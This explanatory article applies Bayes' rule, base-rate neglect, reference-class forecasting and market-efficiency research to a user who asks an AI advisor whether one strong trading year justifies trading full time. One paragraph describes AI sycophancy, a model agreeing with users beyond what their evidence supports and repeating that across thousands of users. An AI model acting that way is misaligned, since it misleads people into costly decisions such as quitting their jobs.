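# Weighing base rates and established theory against a user's personal evidence

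## Base rates, priors and evidence: the background

People who ask for advice often bring evidence from their own lives, and it sometimes conflicts with general knowledge. For example, a patient may feel better after taking a remedy that failed in trials, or an investor may have a very good year in a market that economists consider hard to beat. Whoever advises them has to decide how far one person's experience should move an estimate based on many other people's experience. Probability theory gives a rule for combining the two, and psychologists have studied how closely people follow it for about sixty years. The question now applies to AI systems too, because people bring them the same kinds of evidence.

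Suppose a user tells an AI advisor that their share trading returned 30% over the past year, while the index returned 12%, and asks whether to trade full time. The user's tracking error (the standard deviation of the yearly difference between their return and the index's) is 20%, so luck could easily produce an 18-point lead in a single year. According to the theory of market efficiency, prices already reflect available information, so beating the market after costs is rare. The user needs to know whether the good year came from luck or from an edge, meaning a lasting ability to earn more than the market after adjusting for risk.

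The advisor can fail this user in two ways. It can cite market efficiency and stop there, which gives the twelve months no weight and would presumably give twenty years none either. Or it can agree because the user has a number and sounds convinced, though the same is true of many people who were merely lucky.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A base rate is how often something is true or happens in a group of comparable cases, such as the share of private traders who have an edge. The prior is the probability someone gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. A base rate is often the best available source for a prior, but it is a fact about a group, while a prior is a degree of belief about one case. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is how many times more probable the evidence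 is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Bayes' rule connects these quantities, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A claim's probability equals its odds divided by one plus its odds. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the probability, because the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. For any other ratio, the new probability also depends on the starting one. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a claim from 50% to 80%, but it raises a claim that started at 1% to only about 4%.

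Both ways of failing the trader get a term in this multiplication wrong. An advisor that dismisses any track record, however strong, is in effect setting the likelihood ratio at 1 or the prior at zero. An advisor that gives in to the trader's conviction is assuming that conviction has a high likelihood ratio, which would be true only if traders with an edge sounded convinced far more often than lucky ones do.

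### The cab problem

The standard exercise in applying the rule is the cab problem, given here as in Bar-Hillel's *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1977). In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. A witness identifies it as Green. The court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that they name each colour correctly about 80% of the time and confuse it with the other about 20% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Green?

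The prior odds of Green are 0.15/0.85. The witness says "Green" for 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.20, or 4. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 12 to 17, which is a probability of 12/29, or about 41%.

Of 100 such accidents, 15 involve Green cabs, and the witness calls 12 of those Green. The other 85 involve Blue cabs, and the witness mistakenly calls 17 of those Green. So the witness is right in 12 of the 29 cases where they say "Green".

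The witness's 80% accuracy is an average over everything they say, so it can't be taken as the chance that this identification is right. When the witness says "Blue", they are right in 68 cases out of 71. When they name the rarer colour, they are wrong more often than not, because there are so many Blue cabs to mistake for it.

The testimony still raises the probability substantially, from 15% to 41%. Someone who ignored the witness would stay at 15%, and someone who relied only on the witness would say 80%, both far from the correct figure.

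### Neglect of the base rate

Most people's answers are too high. In Bar-Hillel's data the median answer was 80%, 36% of respondents gave exactly that figure, and only about 10% gave an answer close to 41%. The pattern held when the information was reordered, the two colours were swapped, the base rates were changed, or the problem was put in plain words without numbers. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect, or the base-rate fallacy.

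Kahneman and Tversky (1973) reported the first controlled experiments on how people use base rates in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told one group of participants that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same sketches and judged how probable it was that each man was an engineer. A sketch's likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels out when their odds are compared, so the second group's odds should be 5.44 times the first group's. If the first group says 50%, the second should say about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

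One of the sketches contained nothing relevant to the man's profession. He was 30, married, able, and well liked by his colleagues. Participants agreed that this was uninformative, and both groups put the probability at 50%. With no sketch, the same people correctly answered 30% and 70%. A worthless description led them to ignore a base rate that they knew and could use. This is perhaps the most troubling result for anyone who gives advice, because a user's story nearly always contains a lot of detail, much of which may be irrelevant to the question.

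Kahneman and Tversky explain the results by representativeness, because people judge how probable an outcome is by how well it resembles the evidence. They say participants should have weighted the evidence about the individual by how accurately such evidence predicts, and moved their predictions toward the base rate as the expected accuracy fell. The base rate can be ignored only when predictions are expected to be perfectly accurate.

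Bar-Hillel doubted that resemblance fully explained the neglect of base rates, since a witness's report about a cab does not resemble anything. On her account, people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the most relevant item dominate. Information seems relevant when it concerns the particular case or looks like a cause. She tested this by keeping the numbers of the cab problem and changing the story. Two motors run a pumping station, one of them has caused 85% of past breakdowns, and a device that is right four times in five points at the other. Here people can take the base rate as a fact about a bad motor, and the median answer was 40%, almost exactly correct. The effect varied, however, with medians from 38% to 75% across seven such variants. The published version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1980), keeps the conclusion that people combine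 a base rate with other information when the two seem equally relevant to the case.

A trader's own twelve months of results are about as specific as information gets. If Bar-Hillel is right, the user will tend to find a figure about other traders irrelevant by comparison, however much it should count.

### Conservatism, the opposite error

A few years before the work on base-rate neglect, psychologists had found a seemingly opposite result. Their usual experiment used two bags of poker chips, one with 60% red chips and 40% blue, the other with the proportions reversed. The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew chips from it, and after each draw the participant estimated the probability that it was the mostly red bag. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that participants usually changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule required.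 Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, estimated that participants needed roughly two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should have. Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so four red chips in a row should take a participant from 50% to about 84%. By Edwards's estimate, they would take a typical participant only to 58–69%.

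Edwards thought the main cause was that people understand what each chip means but combine the evidence badly. One of Bar-Hillel's problems shows the same failure. When two witnesses, one 80% reliable and the other 70%, both said the cab was Green, 24 of 29 participants answered 75%. They had averaged the two figures, although a second witness who agrees with the first should strengthen the case.

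*Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) describes base-rate neglect as moving too little toward the prior and conservatism as moving too little away from it. To explain how people can show both, Bar-Hillel argued that an experimenter can produce either result by choosing how strong the evidence is relative to the base rate. She considered conservatism a fluke of the experiments that had found it.

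A more constructive answer comes from Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They started 500 people from even odds and showed them signals of 16 different strengths. When a signal was right at least two thirds of the time, people moved too little. When it was right less than 60% of the time they moved too much, and they treated the very weakest signals as if these were twice as strong as they were. The crossover lay at about 64%. Earlier researchers had hardly looked below it: in a survey covering 21 papers and more than 500 experimental treatments of this kind, not one used a signal that was right less than 60% of the time. Phillips and Edwards had already noticed that conservatism shrank as each piece of evidence became less informative, which fits. The same pattern appears where real money is at stake, in more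 than 5 million sports bets and 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices there moved too much while the outcome was far off and the news told little about it, and too little near the end. (Market prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs, so they are less direct evidence than the experiment.)

This does not explain the cab problem, where people overshoot even though the witness is a strong signal. The experiment could not detect neglect of the base rate, because its odds started out even, and leaving out an even prior does not change the answer. The two errors are separate, but one person can make both, and it is easy to make both in the trader's case. A one-year lead of less than one tracking error is a weak signal, which people tend to overrate, and the prior, which people tend to leave out, is low. Both errors make the trader's edge seem more likely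 than it is.

### How general is the neglect?

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that researchers had overstated base-rate neglect, which textbooks by the 1990s taught as settled fact. He concluded from the experiments that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem is stated in frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the details about the individual. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, had repeated the engineer-lawyer experiment and found that neglect shrank considerably when participants could see for themselves that the sketches were chosen at random.

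The older data are compatible with much of this. The gap between 50% and 55% in the original experiment was small but statistically reliable, so those participants did use the base rate, though far too little. People can use base rates and still use them much less than they should. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater (1996)*, a commentary published alongside Koehler's article, takes roughly this position. It grants that his critique is persuasive but suggests that he overstated it, and it defends both laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard.

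Koehler's other objection matters more for advice. He argues that applying Bayes' rule mechanically can't show that people are wrong, without checking whether its assumptions hold and what the people were trying to do. Even the cab problem tacitly assumes that Blue and Green cabs have hit-and-run accidents in proportion to their numbers. If the Green company hired reckless drivers, 15% would be the wrong prior. The cab problem at least provides a base rate, whereas real base rates, as Koehler points out, are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. An advisor has to estimate the share of traders with an edge, and the figure depends on which traders are counted, which is known as the reference-class problem. Bayes' rule still determines how to combine a prior with a piece of evidence, but a precise answer requires precise inputs, and for the trader both inputs are estimates.

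### The position of an AI advisor

An AI advisor answering the trader has read the theory of market efficiency and a large part of the statistics on private investors, so it will seldom neglect a base rate out of ignorance. But it can know a base rate and still give it no weight, as graduate students in psychology did in another of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments. They predicted a student's field from a personality sketch based on projective tests, such as inkblots. They thought poorly of these tests, and they surely knew that far more students were in the humanities and education than in computer science. Yet more than 95% of them judged computer science more likely, because the sketch sounded like a computer science student.

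The advisor also cannot check what the user says. It has only a sentence claiming a 30% return, not a brokerage statement, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule should measure how much more likely someone with an edge is to write that sentence than someone without one. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, analyze evidence that comes from a partly reliable source. The source's reliability limits how informative the report can be, however striking its content. They suggest that some of the conservatism in the poker-chip experiments was reasonable, since participants had reason to doubt that the draws were really random (often they were not). By the same reasoning, an advisor that updates less than the user's figures would warrant if verified may be correctly allowing for its inability to check them.

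Finally, a single model advises a very large number of people and tends to repeat its mistakes. Human advisers also weigh evidence badly at times, but their mistakes differ, and a client who finds one adviser too credulous may find the next too dismissive. If a model agrees with users more than their evidence justifies, a tendency known as sycophancy, it will do so with thousands of traders who had one lucky year, and some of them will give up their jobs. If it instead relies too heavily on established theory, it will discourage the few who do have an edge, along with users in other fields whose own observations were better than the theory.

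## Choosing the group a user is compared with

The advisor's prior depends on which traders it counts. The trader is a private investor, someone who has kept trading for twelve months, and perhaps also an engineer who buys only semiconductor shares. Each description places the trader in a different reference class, the group of cases used to calculate a base rate, and the share of people with an edge may differ between classes.

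### One person, many groups

The English logician John Venn described the reference-class problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, with an example. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, but they can't be combined to determine whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go. That depends on how English tuberculosis patients fare there, and neither figure counts them separately.

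In *The Theory of Probability*, the twentieth-century philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. If someone has figures on English tuberculosis patients in Madeira, those figures replace the other two sets. If nobody has them, Reichenbach recommends collecting more data. The rule is sensible, but statistics usually become less reliable as the class gets narrower, and the rule doesn't specify where to stop. It also doesn't determine which class to use when two overlap and neither contains the other, as with engineers who trade and people who trade semiconductor shares.

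Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this problem affects the other main interpretations of probability, including versions of the view that a probability is a degree of belief, and not only the frequency interpretation, as many philosophers had thought. A theorist can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then probability no longer guides anyone's decisions. Hájek's partial solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. On this view the trader has no single probability of having an edge, only a probability given one description or another. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which description a person should act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that calling the probability a degree of belief doesn't help until someone settles which objective facts should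 constrain it.

An advisor can at least name the group along with the number. If the advisor says "about 1% of people who day trade" instead of "your chance is 1%", the user can see which group was chosen and dispute the choice.

### Narrow and broad classes

A narrow class resembles the user more closely but contains fewer people, so chance distorts its base rate more. Suppose the advisor could find ten traders who match the user in market, method and capital, and two of them had an edge. The observed rate is 20%, but a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56% could plausibly produce two in ten. A class of several hundred thousand traders has almost no error of this kind, but its members may differ from the user in ways that matter, and adding more of them doesn't correct for those differences.

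Suppose 5% of traders like the user have an edge, compared with 1% of traders in general. An advisor who uses the general figure will always be 4 percentage points too low. An advisor who samples *n* traders like the user will typically be off by √(0.05 × 0.95 / *n*), which falls to 4 points when *n* is about 30. With a smaller sample, the general figure is the better estimate, even though it describes traders less like the user. If the true rate for traders like the user is only 2%, the advisor needs a sample of nearly 200 to do better than the general figure.

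Planners who forecast the cost of a construction project from earlier projects face the same choice. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 papers on the practice. One of these, based on 52 projects, found that matching past projects to the new one on more properties made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects matched.

Several of the methods in that review avoid choosing a single class. Some give more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new one. Others take the broad class as the prior and treat the particulars of the case as evidence, which in odds form looks like this:

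odds in the narrow class = odds in the broad class × likelihood ratio of the detail that defines it

Comparing the user with a narrower group is therefore the same as updating on a detail about the user. An advisor who treats it as an update has to ask how informative the detail is, a question that is easy to skip when the narrower group sounds more like the user.

### Base rates for the trader

Two studies provide unusually good base rates because they cover whole markets. *The cross-section of speculator skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) uses the complete records of the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006. In an average year, about 450,000 people day traded (bought and sold the same share on the same day), and about 277,000 of them did so for more than roughly US$20,000. *Day Trading for a Living?* (Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, 2019) covers everyone who began day trading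 in Brazil's equity futures market between 2013 and 2015, and reports on those who continued for more than 300 days.

| Traders counted | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, more than about US$20,000 of day trades in the year | Profit after costs that year | about 20% |
| Taiwan, all day traders | In the group that profits predictably after costs | under 1% |
| Taiwan, profitable the year before and still trading | Profit after costs again | about 33% |
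| Brazil, more than 300 days of trading | Did not lose money | 3% |
| Brazil, more than 300 days of trading | Earned more than the minimum wage | 1.1% |
| Brazil, more than 300 days of trading | Earned more than a new bank teller | 0.5% |

The 20% and the figure under 1% come from the same market but measure different things. The 20% includes everyone who came out ahead in a given year, whether by luck or skill. To find out who could do it predictably, Barber and colleagues ranked traders on one year's results and measured how each group did in the next. Only the top 4,000 or so went on to earn reliably positive returns after costs, and only the top 1,000 did at the highest legal commission. These groups did well on average, so they include some lucky traders and leave out skilled ones who had a bad year. The user is asking about a lasting edge, so 20% would be the wrong prior.

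Earlier research surveyed by Barber and colleagues found that private investors in general also lose money by trading, on average, and that even the best stock pickers in those studies did not cover their costs. But Barber and colleagues think this research understates skill, because many private investors trade for other reasons, such as raising cash. This broad group is a flawed comparison because many of its members have different aims from the user's.

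People who have lasted a year might be a more promising group, since those who lose money tend to give up. The Brazilian figures come from another market and another product, so they can't show how much lasting a year improves the odds, but they do show that a trader can persist for 300 days and still very probably be losing money. They are also directly relevant to trading full time, because they compare earnings with wages. In an earlier draft, Chague and colleagues reported that the most successful person averaged US$310 a day with a standard deviation of US$2,560, which would be a very uneven income.

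An advisor might also compare the user with traders who have audited records. The Taiwanese data come close, because the exchange recorded every trade and nobody had to rely on a trader's memory. The best 500 traders of one year earned about 0.38% a day on their trades the next year, after costs. More ordinary success was a weaker predictor. Among people who traded in two successive years, about a third of the first year's winners won again in the second, while about a sixth of the first year's losers won in the second.

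A class defined by past success already accounts for the user's own success. If the advisor starts from the 33% rate at which winners win again and then raises the estimate because the user had a winning year, it counts that year twice. It can use the year to choose the class or to set the likelihood ratio, but not both.

For someone who wants to live off day trading, these figures support a prior of perhaps 1–3% before the advisor counts the user's results. That range is a judgment, since both data sets are old and costs and competitors have changed. The user said only "share trading", which could mean holding shares for months, and neither study covers that. The advisor should ask early which kind of trading the user means, since the answer may change the comparison group more than anything else the user could add.

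### The inside view and the outside view

People often fail to look for a reference class. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making with colleagues. He recounts in McKinsey Quarterly that he asked them all to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's group took eight more years to finish the book. The expert had known the other teams' results when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate.

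Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, call the group's first approach the inside view, which means forecasting from the plan and the particulars of the case. Someone taking the outside view sets those particulars aside and looks at how similar cases turned out. They argue that people tend strongly to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. The trader who explains why each purchase was a good idea is taking the inside view, and so is an advisor who discusses only those purchases.

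Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its first use in practice. The forecaster picks a class of completed projects that is large enough to be meaningful and narrow enough to be comparable, works out the distribution of their cost overruns, and places the new project in that distribution. The planners then raise the budget until they can accept the chance of an overrun. Britain made the method mandatory for large public projects in 2003. A later British government report, *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, enlarged the reference classes and added estimates from earlier stages of planning, so that planners could compare an early estimate with other early estimates.

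*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on the results. Before the change, large public projects in Britain overran their budgets by 38% on average. Afterwards, 39 large transport projects overran by 5%. Part of this improvement is due to the bigger budgets, which are harder to exceed, and the earlier group was not limited to transport. A comparison with 68 American projects, whose planners used a different method, addresses some of these doubts. Of the British projects, 62% stayed within budget against a target of 50%, while 53% of the American projects did so against a target of 70%.

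The method corrected the average much better than it predicted single projects. Results for individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. Similarly, the trader can learn from a good reference class how people like them usually do and still be very uncertain about their own results.

Cantarelli and colleagues find the wider record generally positive, with exceptions. In Iceland, existing forecasts were already good enough that the method offered no clear benefit. Another study found that it outperformed other methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Perhaps the most relevant to advice is a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which the method would have stopped some bad projects but also rejected some good ones, with no overall improvement in economic return. Telling every aspiring trader to keep their job would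 likewise turn away some who would have succeeded. Some critics also object that the method corrects for overruns without explaining them. They attribute many overruns to complexity and honest error, while Flyvbjerg emphasizes optimism and deliberate understatement.

### Hand-picked comparisons

The outside view earned its reputation in cases like these, where someone has a data set and a defined class, but people often use the term much more loosely. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lists things he has heard people call the outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting any idea that sounds weird. By his rough estimate, only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The shared name makes the other methods seem more credible, so a single loose analogy can be mistaken for a statistic.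 Kokotajlo doesn't object to reference classes, or even to the looser methods where they are appropriate, but he wants people to drop the label and say which method they are using.

Two replies to Kokotajlo's post defend the term "outside view". One reader says that people misuse plenty of useful words, and that asking someone what they mean is better than banning the word. Another keeps the distinction but defines outside reasoning as reasoning from patterns across cases and inside reasoning as reasoning from mechanisms, and adds that neither label makes an argument good. This seems a reasonable way to keep the terms, and it drops the suggestion that the outside view has science behind it, which was Kokotajlo's main complaint.

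The trader and the advisor can both choose a comparison group that suits their argument. The trader can point to famous investors who also started with a very good year, but that group includes only people already known to have succeeded. The advisor can answer that most traders fail, with no particular group of traders in mind. Either can fix this by saying who is in the group, how many people it includes and what counts as success.

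### Broken legs

Sometimes a single fact makes the statistics irrelevant. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A sociologist's formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible sociologist would abandon the formula's prediction.

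Facts like this are much stronger evidence than most personal details. To bring the professor's 90% down to 1%, the broken leg has to be almost 900 times as likely on a night when the professor stays at home as on a night out. For the trader, raising a prior of 1% to even odds would take a likelihood ratio of 99. Barber and colleagues worked out what an exceptionally promising profile was worth in Taiwan, combining past profits, heavy trading, a focus on a few stocks and several other traits. It raised the chance of a profitable year from 18.6% to 31.4%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 2. (The ratio for having a real edge could be higher, because one profitable year is a noisy sign of an edge.)

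Meehl also warned that people see "broken legs", or reasons to overrule a prediction, where there are none. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed studies in which clinicians could see a formula's prediction and overrule it. The clinicians generally did worse than if they had followed the formula, because they found too many exceptions. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a similar habit among project planners, which researchers call uniqueness bias. Planners with this bias believe "our project is different", however similar earlier projects were. Every case has details that the statistics leave out, so anyone who wants an exception can find a detail that seems to justify one. People who overrule a base rate seldom learn how often doing so made their predictions more accurate.

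A temporary waiver of fees might be a real broken leg for the trader. Suppose the user trades many times a day, and the broker charged no commission this year under an offer that has just ended. The 500 most active day traders in Taiwan earned about 0.14% a day before costs and lost about 0.07% a day after them. A method like those traders' could make money in a year without fees and lose it in the next. Users are less likely to volunteer a fact like this than one in their favour, so the advisor will often have to ask for the fee schedule and calculate what the user would have earned after fees.

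### When a detail should change the class

Suppose the user replies that the figures for other traders don't apply because they are an engineer, study the market for four hours every evening and buy only semiconductor shares. The advisor should first ask whether these details are more common among traders who succeed than among those who fail. Long hours may be equally common in both groups. There is some evidence that specialization helps, since Taiwanese traders who concentrated on a few stocks did modestly better. Past performance was by far the best predictor among those traders, and the advisor will already count it as evidence.

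A reference class is also more trustworthy if the advisor could have named it before hearing how the year went. It is fair to class a user as a semiconductor specialist if they have always specialized in semiconductors, but not if they mention semiconductors because those shares happened to soar. One way to check is to imagine that the user had trailed the index by 18 points. If the advisor would then have ignored the user's engineering degree, they should not give it weight now.

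Even a relevant detail may define a group too small to give a reliable base rate. Unless the results of at least a few dozen comparable traders are known, the advisor should keep the broad base rate and adjust it slightly for the detail. It should set the base rate aside only for a fact that it can check and that almost determines the outcome by itself, like the broken leg. The engineer has offered no such fact, so the advisor might reasonably raise a prior of 1% to 2% before considering the 30% return.

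## How much weight an established theory deserves

A base rate doesn't explain why an outcome is rare. If about 1% of day traders have an edge, beating the market may be nearly impossible, or most day traders may be careless. An engineer who studies the market every evening should find the second explanation much more encouraging. To choose between them, the advisor needs a domain theory, an established account of how a field works that predicts which claims in it are likely.

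A theory supplies a mechanism. If that mechanism explains why exceptions are rare, the advisor can apply the estimate to markets and methods for which nobody has counted the winners. The mechanism also shows what a real exception would look like, and therefore what to ask the user.

### How competition makes an edge rare

Market efficiency comes from competition. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* gives the example of a signal that a share will be worth more in future. Traders who notice the signal buy the share, which pushes up the price until it fully reflects the signal. Suppose the engineer reads that a chipmaker has won a large order and correctly works out that its shares are worth $110 instead of $100. If analysts at several funds read the same announcement that morning, their buying will probably push the price close to $110 before the engineer gets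 home, so the engineer's correct valuation will earn nothing extra.

*Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) gave the theory its standard form, in which prices always "fully reflect" available information, and sorted the evidence by kind of information. Weak-form tests check whether past prices help to predict future ones, as people who trade on chart patterns assume. Semi-strong tests check whether prices reflect all public information, such as company accounts. Strong-form tests check whether some investors profit from information that others cannot get. Fama found no important evidence against efficiency in the first two kinds of test and only limited evidence in the third.

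Fama also called the full hypothesis extreme and said nobody should expect it to be literally true. An advisor who tells the trader that an edge is impossible is therefore claiming more than Fama did.

### The arithmetic of active management

A second argument supports a similar conclusion about the average investor and doesn't depend on any assumption about information. The economist William Sharpe set it out in 1991 as the "arithmetic of active management". Passive investors hold every stock in the market in proportion to its total market value, and all other investors are active. Before costs, passive investors therefore earn the market return. The market return is the weighted average of the two groups' returns, so active investors must also earn it on average. Active investors pay more for research and trading, so after costs they earn less on average than passive investors.

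If the market returns 12% and costs are 1.5% for active investors and 0.1% for passive ones, the average active dollar earns 10.5% and the average passive dollar 11.9%. This would hold even if prices were absurd. Some active investors can still beat the market, but before costs, their extra returns come entirely from other active investors who trail it.

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, disputes the equality. The market portfolio changes over time, for example when companies issue shares, so passive investors have to trade to keep up with it, and active investors as a group can gain at their expense. This doesn't help a particular trader much, since they would still have to be better than most of the others.

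### Why some edges must exist

Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices already reflected all available information, nobody could earn back the cost of research. People would then stop doing research, and prices would no longer reflect all that information.

In their model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Part of the risky asset's return is knowable in advance for a fee, and the rest is unknowable. Traders who pay the fee buy when the news is good, which raises the price and reveals some of the news to everyone else. The price doesn't reveal all of it, because it also moves with random changes in supply. As more traders pay, the price reveals more and paying becomes less worthwhile. The market settles where both groups are equally well off after the fee, and at that point:

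share of the knowable part that the price leaves hidden = (e^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

Here *a* is the traders' aversion to risk, *c* is the fee, and *n* is the variance of the knowable part of the return divided by the variance of the unknowable part. If *ac* is 0.05 and *n* is 1, the price leaves out about 11% of what research could reveal. Doubling the fee raises this to about 22%, and if the information is free, the price leaves out nothing.

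In the model, the earnings from research only make up for its cost, and everyone pays the same fee, so the fact that research earns something doesn't show that the trader has an edge. An edge requires getting information more cheaply than the people one trades against. An engineer who learns at work which components are in short supply might have that advantage, though trading on an employer's confidential information may be illegal. A trader who describes a good feel for the market has not identified any such advantage.

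Fama (1991) returned to the theory two decades after his first review, in a second article titled *Efficient Capital Markets*. He agreed that the extreme version is surely false and preferred a weaker one, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on any more of it would cost more than it earned. He also reported good evidence that corporate insiders are one exception, because they have private information that prices do not fully reflect.

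### The joint-hypothesis problem

The theory is hard to test because an edge has to remain after adjusting for risk, and that adjustment requires a model of what return is fair for the risk taken. If investors seem to earn too much, either the market is inefficient or the model is wrong, and it's often impossible to tell which from the data. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem and considers it a more serious obstacle than uncertainty about costs.

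By some estimates, as much as 40% of the variation in share returns over periods of two to ten years was predictable. One explanation is that investors get carried away and prices later return to sensible levels. Another is that investors reasonably demand higher returns in some business conditions than in others. Fama leaned toward the second but conceded that the tests did not establish it. He thought it would probably remain impossible to say precisely how efficient markets are. In his view, the most direct evidence comes from studies of how prices respond to particular announcements, and it mostly supports efficiency.

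The trader's 18-point lead has the same problem. Suppose cash pays 4% and the trader's shares tend to move 1.5 times as much as the index. In a year when the index returns 12%, the capital asset pricing model, a standard account of risk and return, gives an expected return of 4% + 1.5 × (12% − 4%), or 16%, which leaves 14 points of the lead unexplained. If semiconductor shares had an excellent year, a model that included the sector might explain most of those 14 points.

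### How professional funds have done

If skill were common, it should show up among professional money managers. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) measured the alpha of 3,156 actively managed American share funds from 1984 to 2006. A fund's alpha is its average return beyond that of a similar passive portfolio. Across all the money in the funds, alpha was about zero before fees and around −1% a year after them, as the arithmetic would suggest.

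Separating skilled managers from lucky ones was harder. Fama and French subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, creating an artificial history where every manager had exactly enough skill to cover costs. They then drew months at random from this history, recalculated every fund's alpha, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The results show how good the best funds would look through luck alone.

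About 30% of the real funds had a positive alpha after costs, but most of them were probably lucky. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample. Simulated funds at that rank did even better in about nine of every ten simulations, so most of the real ones probably did not have enough skill to cover their costs. Fama and French expected even the top 3% of past winners to do only about as well as low-cost index funds in future.

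Fund returns before fees did show some real skill. The results are consistent with true alphas that average zero and have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, which would put about one fund in six above 1.25% and one in forty above 2.5%. The estimate of a single fund's alpha had a typical error of 3.4% a year, which is why the skilled managers are so hard to identify.

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that this method can fail to reject the hypothesis that no manager has skill, even when some funds earn large risk-adjusted returns. The true number of skilled managers could therefore be higher than Fama and French suggest. Harvey and Liu also find that a rival method, which had produced more optimistic results, detects skill where there is none.

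Private traders also differ from funds in ways that could help them. Fama and French found that much of the best performance before fees came from tiny funds, and assumed that less diversified funds have more room to do well or badly. A private trader with a few shares is both small and undiversified. But a lead of 18 points a year would be more than fourteen standard deviations above the average fund's alpha, so the advisor shouldn't attribute all of it to skill.

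More recent figures show the same pattern. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which licenses its indices to funds, regularly publishes a scorecard called SPIVA that compares active funds with those indices. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, and that 79% had trailed it in 2025. High fees don't fully explain this, because 67% of institutional accounts in the same category trailed in 2025 even before fees, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*.

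Emerging-market funds did better, with only 38% trailing their index in the first half of 2026. These markets may be less efficient, but half a year is too short to tell. Among funds investing in medium-sized American companies, 74% trailed in the same period, whereas S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard Mid-Year 2025* (2025) reported only 25% a year earlier. Managers can't have lost their skill that quickly. In the earlier period large companies did best, so managers could beat an index of medium-sized companies by holding some larger ones. In 2026 large companies lagged, so this no longer worked.

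Longer periods are more informative, and active managers do worse over them. A study covered by InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) found that only 5% of active funds holding large American growth companies survived ten years and beat their passive benchmark. Over twenty years, fewer than 1% did, and 66% closed. The category matters a good deal, since 25.5% of funds holding large value companies succeeded over ten years. Funds that outperform also tend not to keep doing so. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* describes outperformance as "fleeting", though generally more persistent than in previous years.

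### Trading by language models

Trading agents built on language models provide another test, because their developers have also reported beating the market over short periods. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two of these agents, FinMem and FinAgent. The original evaluations each covered about six months and five or six shares, much like a private trader's first good year.

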